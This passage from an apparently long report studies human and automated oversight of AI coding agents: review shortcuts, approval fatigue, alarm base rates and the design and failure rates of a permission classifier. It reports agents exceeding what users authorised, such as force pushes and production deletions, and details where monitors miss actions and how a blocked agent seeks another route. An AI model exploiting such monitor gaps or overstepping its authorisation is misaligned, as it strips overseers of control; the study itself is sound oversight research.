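| Post hoc review | Read the diff, run tests, or ask another model to judge the result | Code they didn't write takes longer to understand, and every correction means another review |

The developers rarely monitored a run in real time and relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who did skimmed it. One developer tried to redirect a straying agent, but it didn't get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

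Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers watched so little because they had already split the work into small tasks. Each run was short and fairly simple, so a glance seemed enough. If that is right, the finding may not hold for longer runs. By contrast, the developers whom Park and colleagues observed in 2026 treated monitoring as a separate stage of their work, although they were working in front of a researcher.

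### Four shortcuts in review

Participants discussed review after the run more than any other form of oversight, and they had found ways to make it quicker. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. One participant checked the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it fails if the agent departs from the plan.

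Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the source code if the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted.

A third shortcut was to skim. One participant looked through the names and inputs of all the functions in a change and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. Skimming can reveal a missing component but is unlikely to reveal a wrong comparison inside a function that belongs in the change.

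Finally, developers trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but two models may well make the same mistake. This shortcut is the most worrying of the four because it leads people to check unfamiliar work the least.

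Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations and explain them through bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information settle for good enough choices. The developers also varied their effort with the task. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would ask how the code behaved, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through.

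### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, using usage records that don't depend on what developers remember or admit. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product around ten times.

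Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance and can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may have developed a better sense of when that is necessary.

The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment, but not whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. It also doesn't necessarily show that the person was inspecting the work closely. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions from users of all levels, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can often notice without reading any code.

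Anthropic offers two further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users may also have approved actions manually because that was the product's default at the time. Automatic review is now the default, so anyone repeating the comparison would have to measure approval differently.

Researchers would need to know which turns contained mistakes to tell skill from complacency. If an agent makes a serious mistake in ten of 100 turns, nine interruptions could stop nine of those mistakes or none of them. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That suggests the agent needed less help, but a model judged whether tasks succeeded, and it could have counted a task with an unnoticed error as a success.

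Experienced people may also have more to check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that one prompt led to an average of ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at the average speed for ordinary prose. In sessions where the user appeared to be an expert on the task, the output was typically 3,200 words, compared with 600 for novices. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, so the agent chose most of what a reviewer finds in the code.

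### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in a coding agent's work to measure how many of them participants caught. They were mainly interested in silent defects, which are errors that no test or warning reveals. The 36 participants knew at least basic Python and used the agent to write six short functions for tasks such as managing class bookings and payments. The researchers controlled whether the agent's first version was correct.

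| Condition | Agent's code | Supplied checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that points out the problem |

Each participant completed two rounds of three tasks, working under each condition once per round. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. Their code had to pass the supplied checks before they could submit it, but the instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality. Between rounds, participants saw how well their first three solutions had actually performed.

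Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied widely between tasks. In one, the agent's code should have subtracted refunds from a member's total charges but didn't, and nine of 12 participants fixed it. In another, the code was supposed to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and the next starting at ten. Only one of 12 fixed that. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and isn't an estimate of how many errors developers miss at work.

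People who missed a defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who fixed the defect were only slightly more confident, so a team lead who asks Priya whether she is sure about a change would learn very little from her answer.

Time spent was a better indicator of whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the code, so five more minutes of review would not necessarily have caught the remaining defects.

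People who caught a defect also spent more of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. A tool that measures attention by counting keystrokes could therefore classify a careful reviewer as absent. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

Better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. With only 36 participants, this is weak evidence against the idea that people learn to spot agents' mistakes just by using agents a lot.

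### Where the checking broke down

Most participants tried to check the work. Dissanayake and colleagues combined recorded actions with participants' messages and test inputs to trace how far each attempt got.

| Furthest point reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one behind the defect | 5 |
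| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The largest group of misses involved checks that were unlikely to expose the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without first working out what might be wrong. Even a test with a cancelled charge would have passed despite the refund defect. A useful test would enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. One successful participant noticed that the example supplied for another task never mixed capital and lowercase letters, tried a mixed input and saw it fail.

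In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't realise what it meant. These participants needed to know what the correct result was, so showing the expected value beside the actual one might have helped them more than a more detailed log.

Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, which they did in over 90% of cases in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Their confidence hardly changed. Seeing their earlier results may have taught them what to look for. One participant who had failed a task suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. Practice with the interface could also explain some of the improvement.

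### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly renews people's attention to the agent's work, and that one success may be enough to undo the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

This result is interesting but fragile. The 9% comes from only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. This comparison is imperfect because everyone had already seen one visible failure by the second round, but it suggests that chance or the particular tasks contributed to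 the very low figure.

The experiment differs from ordinary work in other ways. Participants reviewed single functions, not changes spread across a large project, and one said the low stakes gave little reason to make an effort. Real developers may check more carefully when a mistake would affect customers. But the agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks, and a developer whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to be suspicious and may miss more mistakes.

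### Fatigue, lost skills and divided attention

In research for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why people miss rare problems. People in his Clock Test watched a pointer move in single steps and had to report occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and declined more slowly over the next hour and a half. This drop in performance during a long watch for rare events is called the vigilance decrement. Shorter watches, breaks and feedback all helped.

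Someone who follows an agent's log for an hour is in a similar position, because most steps are ordinary and serious mistakes are rare. But an error in code may take several minutes to understand, whereas a double step is easy to recognise once seen. Long watches are also unusual, since half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, however, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. None of the studies described above measured whether people get worse at finding an agent's mistakes the longer they watch.

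In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever they couldn't automate. The operator must notice when the machine fails and take over, often in unusual situations that demand more skill. But an operator who only watches gets little practice, so their skills fade.

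An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. People who use coding agents have to catch up in the same way. A participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study wanted a very small change, something like a font size, and spent quite a while finding out how the agent's code worked.

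The evidence that using agents erodes programming skill is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 AI users before their experiment, and one said their own coding skills were "getting rusty". Advanced programmers did better in the experiment, which shows why losing skill would matter, but it compared different people at one time and didn't track anyone's skills over months.

Bainbridge also described monitoring as an impossible task when a computer makes decisions faster, and with more information, than a person can. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The same problem arises when an agent edits dozens of files while its supervisor is still reading the first. However, code usually doesn't have to go into use immediately, so developers can test it, compare it with the old version and postpone its release, whereas a pilot has to keep flying while working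 out what is wrong.

Giving people something to do doesn't guarantee their attention either. Bainbridge observed that supervisors tried to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Some AI users in the interviews likewise described approving commands without examining them.

Complacency has a different cause from the vigilance decrement. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that it arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Developers often have several tasks at once because they turn to something else while the agent works, and supervising several agents adds more competition. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, so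 the experienced users in Anthropic's data were not necessarily watching well.

Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, though. Participants in the silent-defect experiment had one short task at a time and nothing else to do, yet they missed most of the defects. Many had chosen an uninformative test or misread its result. Reminding people who make these mistakes to pay attention might lead them to repeat the same useless check.

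### When is it reasonable to check less?

A developer could reply that selective attention is rational when the agent is usually right. Reading everything takes time that might be better used for other work, and Dissanayake and colleagues agree that exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegating. But a check is still worthwhile if the chance of a defect, multiplied by the chance that the check finds it and by the harm this would prevent, outweighs the effort of checking.

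Suppose that one change in 20 has a silent defect, that a close review finds half of these defects, and that each one missed would later take two hours to deal with. A review then saves an average of three minutes (0.05 × 0.5 × 120). If the review takes five minutes, Priya would be right to skip it. But if a defect in the login system would take 20 hours to deal with, the same review saves an average of 30 minutes, and she should do it. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why a developer can sensibly ignore the code of a prototype and still read every line of a payment system.

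A signal that separates risky changes from safe ones makes selective checking much more effective. Suppose 100 changes contain five defects, and a signal marks 20 changes that include four of them. Using the same two-hour figure as before, reviewing all 100 changes would take 500 minutes and save 300, while reviewing only the marked ones would take 100 minutes and save 240. The argument for selective attention depends on having such a signal, and the signals developers commonly use are poor. Silent defects pass the tests by definition, people feel nearly as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, and a long run time is a weak indicator of a single wrong comparison.

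A developer's past experience can mislead too. If Priya never looks closely at changes that pass their tests, she will count every undiscovered defect as a success and conclude that the agent is more reliable than it is. She could correct for this by examining a few changes at random, including ones that seem fine, and recording what she finds. Participants improved after seeing their first-round results, which gives this idea some support, though the experiment didn't test it separately.

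The agent itself can provide a signal by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement may also not realize that it needs to ask.

Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and that alarms should signal rare events that people must notice quickly. For coding agents, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing what the passing checks establish and highlighting requirements that no test covers. In the billing task, a message such as "no test includes a refund" would have shown participants where to look, and might have helped some of those who only reran the supplied example. The researchers haven't tested such messages. The messages would have to appear mainly when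 something needs attention, because people tend to stop reading warnings that rarely point to a real problem.

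## Why do people stop reading permission prompts and alerts?

Most permission prompts don't point to a real problem. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A developer may answer dozens of these requests in an afternoon, nearly all for harmless commands such as running the tests. People pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows, a decline known as approval fatigue.

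### A 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve single commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the prompts. If an agent asks to run 10,000 commands and five of them are harmful, a perfect reviewer who reads every word will still approve 99.95% of them. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks. Developers may want to change many details in a plan, and one way to do that in Claude Code is to answer "No, keep planning", so some of the 39% may be ordinary revisions.

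People's settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These choices can allow far more than the command that prompted them. For example, a rule that allows any Python program also allows every Python script the agent writes later.

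Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This is risky because a harmful action can be harder to catch later than faulty code. For example, a command that reads a password file may leave no trace in the diff. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The survey can't establish why, but it gives little support to the idea that telling people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

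### One dangerous command

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had blocked.

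| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped the command, together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Anthropic's article does not include this calculation.

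The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of those commands, or about 16. Some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognize as harmful. A human backup is most useful when it catches what the classifier misses.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue and resembles the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare events as a long watch goes on. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start.

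Fatigue also can't explain most of the failure, because more than 80% of testers approved the dangerous command early on, before they had seen many prompts.

### Prompts that are hard to judge

People may stop reading permission prompts partly because a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let all actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step, authorises whatever code is in the script.

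*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common approval prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the user the least information. Diffs, which accompany file edits, and plans, which accompany whole tasks, contain more. This may partly explain why users push back on plans but approve commands.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to let an agent act. Practitioners considered the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The text of a command gives few of these facts. If an agent asks to delete a folder called `build`, the developer has to work out whether the folder contains anything that the program can't regenerate. A prompt such as "Deletes 340 generated files, which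 the next build will recreate" would let the developer decide in a few seconds.

Better wording won't solve the whole problem, though. Anthropic describes the planted command as clearly dangerous, so many of its testers presumably didn't read the prompt, or read it and didn't care.

### Can the tester study be trusted?

The testers had little reason to care, because they had no project of their own to lose and were presumably there to finish the coding task. A developer connected to a production database may read more carefully, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers at work would catch such a command.

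The article also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier wrongly blocked safe commands, so it compares only how well they caught dangerous ones. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, but it would have been useless because no safe command could run.

Anthropic made a second comparison using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

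But users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for the most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review is just as good.

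Anthropic sells the product that did better in the tester study, and no independent group appears to have repeated the study. The closest thing to outside support is an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. This agrees with Anthropic's general finding that people approve harmful actions, but it doesn't confirm how much better the classifier did than people.

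### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *permission modes*, the reference page for these settings, gives the order in which Claude Code evaluates an action in auto mode:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or force a prompt. It sets aside rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. It allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
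3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task.

Priya's push to the branch `fix-login` would normally go ahead without a prompt. A force push, which can overwrite work already on the server, would trigger one unless she had asked for that particular force push. Telling the agent "you can force-push" without naming the branch isn't enough.

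The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It normally doesn't receive the agent's own messages, which could influence its decision with a persuasive excuse, or the results of tool calls, which could include hostile instructions from a file or web page.

In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier worked in two stages. The first stage was fast, gave only a yes or no, and erred towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage reasoned about the same material and could reverse the decision. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised.

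| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the false blocks but let more harmful actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, by a standard calculation for small samples. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the current rates may differ.

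In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't mention a force push. Anthropic wrote that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

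A user can also set limits in conversation. If Priya writes "don't push until I've reviewed it", the classifier treats that as a reason to block a push. But like other early instructions, the limit can get lost in a long session, so a written rule that denies the command is more reliable.

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses and Claude Code asks the user again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. This returns the hardest decisions to people, who did far worse than the classifier in Anthropic's experiment. However, a prompt that appears after several blocks is rare and gives people an obvious reason for suspicion, so they may read it more closely. The tester study didn't examine such prompts. In a run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent continues the rest of its work.

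Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March and recorded its general release on 10 July. In mid-August, less than five months after the preview, Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscriptions. Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed for a November version of the program. Non-interactive runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

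Some critics would rather not have a model make these decisions at all. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in March that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against hostile instructions because its results aren't predictable. He prefers a sandbox, which has fixed limits. A sandbox can also reduce fatigue, since a harness can let commands run inside it without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. However, somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and a mistake there may go unnoticed.

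### Four real alerts and a hundred false ones

Suppose a company alerts a supervisor to suspicious actions instead of blocking them automatically. Its agents take 10,000 actions, of which five are harmful. The detector catches 89% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It produces about four true alerts (5 × 0.89) and 100 false ones (9,995 × 0.01), so the supervisor has to open about 23 alerts to find each harmful action.

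This is the base-rate problem. When harmful actions are rare, even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more alerts than all the real problems together. If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then the share of alerts that are true is:

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The table applies this to the same 10,000 actions. The third row uses Anthropic's March rates for both stages, but Anthropic's two test sets came from different sources, and the five harmful actions are still an assumption.

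| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 1% | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| 100% | 1% | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 83% | 0.4% | 4 | 40 | 9% |
| 89% | 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 31% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes an alert much more likely to be real, whereas catching every harmful action barely improves the odds. Prompting for every action is the extreme case. The person sees 9,995 harmless requests and five harmful ones, or one real problem per 2,000 prompts.

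When auto mode blocks an action by mistake, the agent receives the block first and usually finds another approach, so it can often retry without needing the user's attention. Claude Code notifies the user of blocked actions but doesn't require a response.

The same arithmetic applies to claims that a classifier is working. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts contained a block, which the company saw as evidence that auto mode was doing useful work. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless tool calls, the median in TraceLab, has a 9.5% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. False alarms alone could therefore produce a figure close to Gusto's. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocks to learn whether they were useful.

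### The cry-wolf effect

People who receive many false alarms respond less often or more slowly to later alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be real. This is a sensible way to save effort when missing an alarm does little harm, but it is dangerous when missing one could mean losing a database.

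False alarms don't always lead people to ignore alerts. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) analysed 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings didn't neglect the true ones or respond to them more slowly. They were already watching the traffic and often acted before the warning came. A developer who relies on alerts so that they can do something else doesn't have this knowledge of the agent's work to fall back on.

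### Alarms in hospitals, refineries and security teams

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from patient monitors in five hospital intensive care units. Most made no sound, but staff still heard 187 alarms per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 of the alarms that signaled irregular heart rhythms, and 89% were false.

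Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had received more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. Their work is closer to that of a developer with a screen full of prompts than most laboratory experiments are, but the nurses may have been slower because they were busier at those times.

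Changing alert settings can help a great deal. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a heart unit that revised its default alarm settings and let nurses adjust the limits for individual patients. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, with no reported increase in harm to patients. The study compared one unit before and after the change, so other influences may have contributed, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

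Operators of refineries and chemical plants face bursts of alarms when something goes wrong. The UK's Health and Safety Executive reported that two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. The industry guide *EEMUA 191* recommends an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. A developer who answers 50 prompts in two hours gets one every 2.4 minutes, about four times the recommended maximum rate.

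Plant engineers reduce the alarm load by asking what the operator should do when each alarm sounds. If there is no answer, they remove the alarm. They also reserve the highest priority for a small share of those that remain. A team with coding agents could apply the same rule and remove alerts for which it has no planned response, such as "agent finished a step".

Security analysts said in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) that many supposed false alarms were technically correct. The software had detected what it was designed to detect, such as an unusual login, but there was an innocent explanation. Similarly, an alert can correctly report that a coding agent deployed to production when the developer had asked it to. Someone who knows about the request can dismiss the alert at once, but a central security team may need half an hour to find out.

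Context can sometimes reduce that work. In *NoDoze*, Hassan and colleagues (2019) ranked security alerts by how unusual the whole chain of events behind each one was. They estimated that this would cut false alarms by 84% at the company where they tested it and save analysts more than 90 hours a week. For a coding agent, the equivalent chain runs from the developer's request to the command.

### Alternatives to a prompt for every action

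Developers can also be asked less often, at points where they have more to judge.

| Alternative | What the person reviews | What may get through |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The intended steps, before work starts | Actions that depart from the plan |
| Milestone check-ins | The work so far, at points such as the end of a design or before a merge | Harm between two milestones |
| Batching | Several low-risk actions together | One harmful action in a long list |
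| Severity levels | Only actions above a chosen level of risk | Actions with the wrong level |
| Learned autonomy | Actions unlike those the person has approved before | Actions that resemble a careless approval |

Users' 39% rejection rate suggests that they engage with plans, but no comparable experiment has planted a dangerous step in a plan and counted who noticed it. The evidence for milestones is mainly about preference. In a study of 48 people by Zhou and colleagues, 81% preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end, but that doesn't show that people catch more mistakes that way.

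Batching approval requests suits actions that a person can undo. A reviewer could check 12 file edits in one diff, and if she missed a mistake, she could restore the old version from Git. Approving 12 database commands in one list would be riskier, because she might stop reading at the fourth and approve a later one that can't be undone.

Severity levels let a team reserve prompts for serious cases. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a hook that sent each pending action to a small model. According to Vorwerck, it approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person in Slack. Zhou now uses auto mode for all his coding, but still checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' pull requests before they go out. A manager at Garner Health likewise configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people.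 An embarrassing message may do little technical damage, but it can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow blocked less unwanted behaviour than those who approved each action or left the decisions to a model. People may find it hard to foresee what an agent will try, or may write rules that are too permissive.

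### Hedwig

Software could instead learn when to ask from a developer's decisions. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) first surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, the most common concern.

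Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for permission. Its harness first applies fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder. For other actions, it calculates a score between 0 and 1 from a weighted sum of 13 properties, including the size of the change, how much of the project it affects, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. It adjusts the weights after each of the developer's decisions.

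| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | The action goes ahead and appears only in the closing summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | The action goes ahead, with a note for the developer to inspect after the run |
| Below 0.20 | Hedwig stops and asks |

The middle band is a useful compromise between silence and interruption, provided the action is reversible. Hedwig doesn't yet account for reversibility, so a low-scoring but harmless edit could trigger a prompt while an irreversible action goes through with only a note.

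Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, on two small tasks with 11 file changes. A language model classified four of the changes as ones the cautious developer would want to see. Hedwig prompted the developer about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the cautious developer's wishes in its instruction file, prompted about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig prompted four times and Claude Code never did. Each set-up ran once, and no real developers took part, so the test shows that the mechanism can work but not that it helps people.

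Some of the learned weights are also puzzling. In a separate demonstration, the weight for risky kinds of change moved towards automatic approval when the developer was cautious and towards asking for approval when the developer was permissive, the opposite of what the researchers' definition of the signs would suggest. Other weights may have compensated, but a developer who inspected the settings would struggle to explain them.

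Hedwig learns partly from approvals, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If Priya approves 50 prompts without reading them, the software may treat this as evidence that she trusts the agent with such actions and stop prompting her. Hedwig also records how carefully she reviews changes, which could reduce the problem. She can withdraw trust from one part of the project without resetting the rest, but she would first have to notice that the prompts had stopped for something she cares about.

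## How many agents can one person supervise?

A developer who is waiting for one agent can start a second, and then a third. The extra agents are useful only if the developer has time to answer their questions and check their work. Researchers have tried since the early 2000s to calculate how many robots one person can control.

### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

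fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each of Priya's coding agents can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of her attention. Each agent takes three minutes in every 15, or a fifth of her time, so her fan-out, the number of agents she can supervise, is 12/3 + 1 = 5. While she helps one, the other four keep running, and she gets back to the first just as its 12 minutes are up.

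If she also needs three minutes on each visit to remember what the agent was doing and see what has changed, her interaction time doubles to six minutes and her fan-out falls to 12/6 + 1 = 3.

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They thought understanding the situation would probably limit fan-out the most, however capable the robots become, and expected it to take more effort as the number of robots grows. A drone pilot may understand the situation quickly. *FleetScape* (2026), which used fan-out to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for an experiment, allowed five seconds for a pilot to do so before taking manual control. A developer returning to an agent that has rewritten four files will usually need much longer.

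Neglect time is also easy to misjudge. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Priya's agent may work for 12 minutes without asking a question, but if it misunderstood the request in the second minute, she could safely ignore it for only two minutes. A longer neglect time isn't always better. Slowing a robot down increases it, and a slower test suite would do the same for a coding agent, but neither gets more work done.

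Experiments with robots haven't produced one number that applies everywhere. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study of a simulated search in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. The earlier researchers suspected that this figure depended heavily on the task.

### Agents that wait for attention

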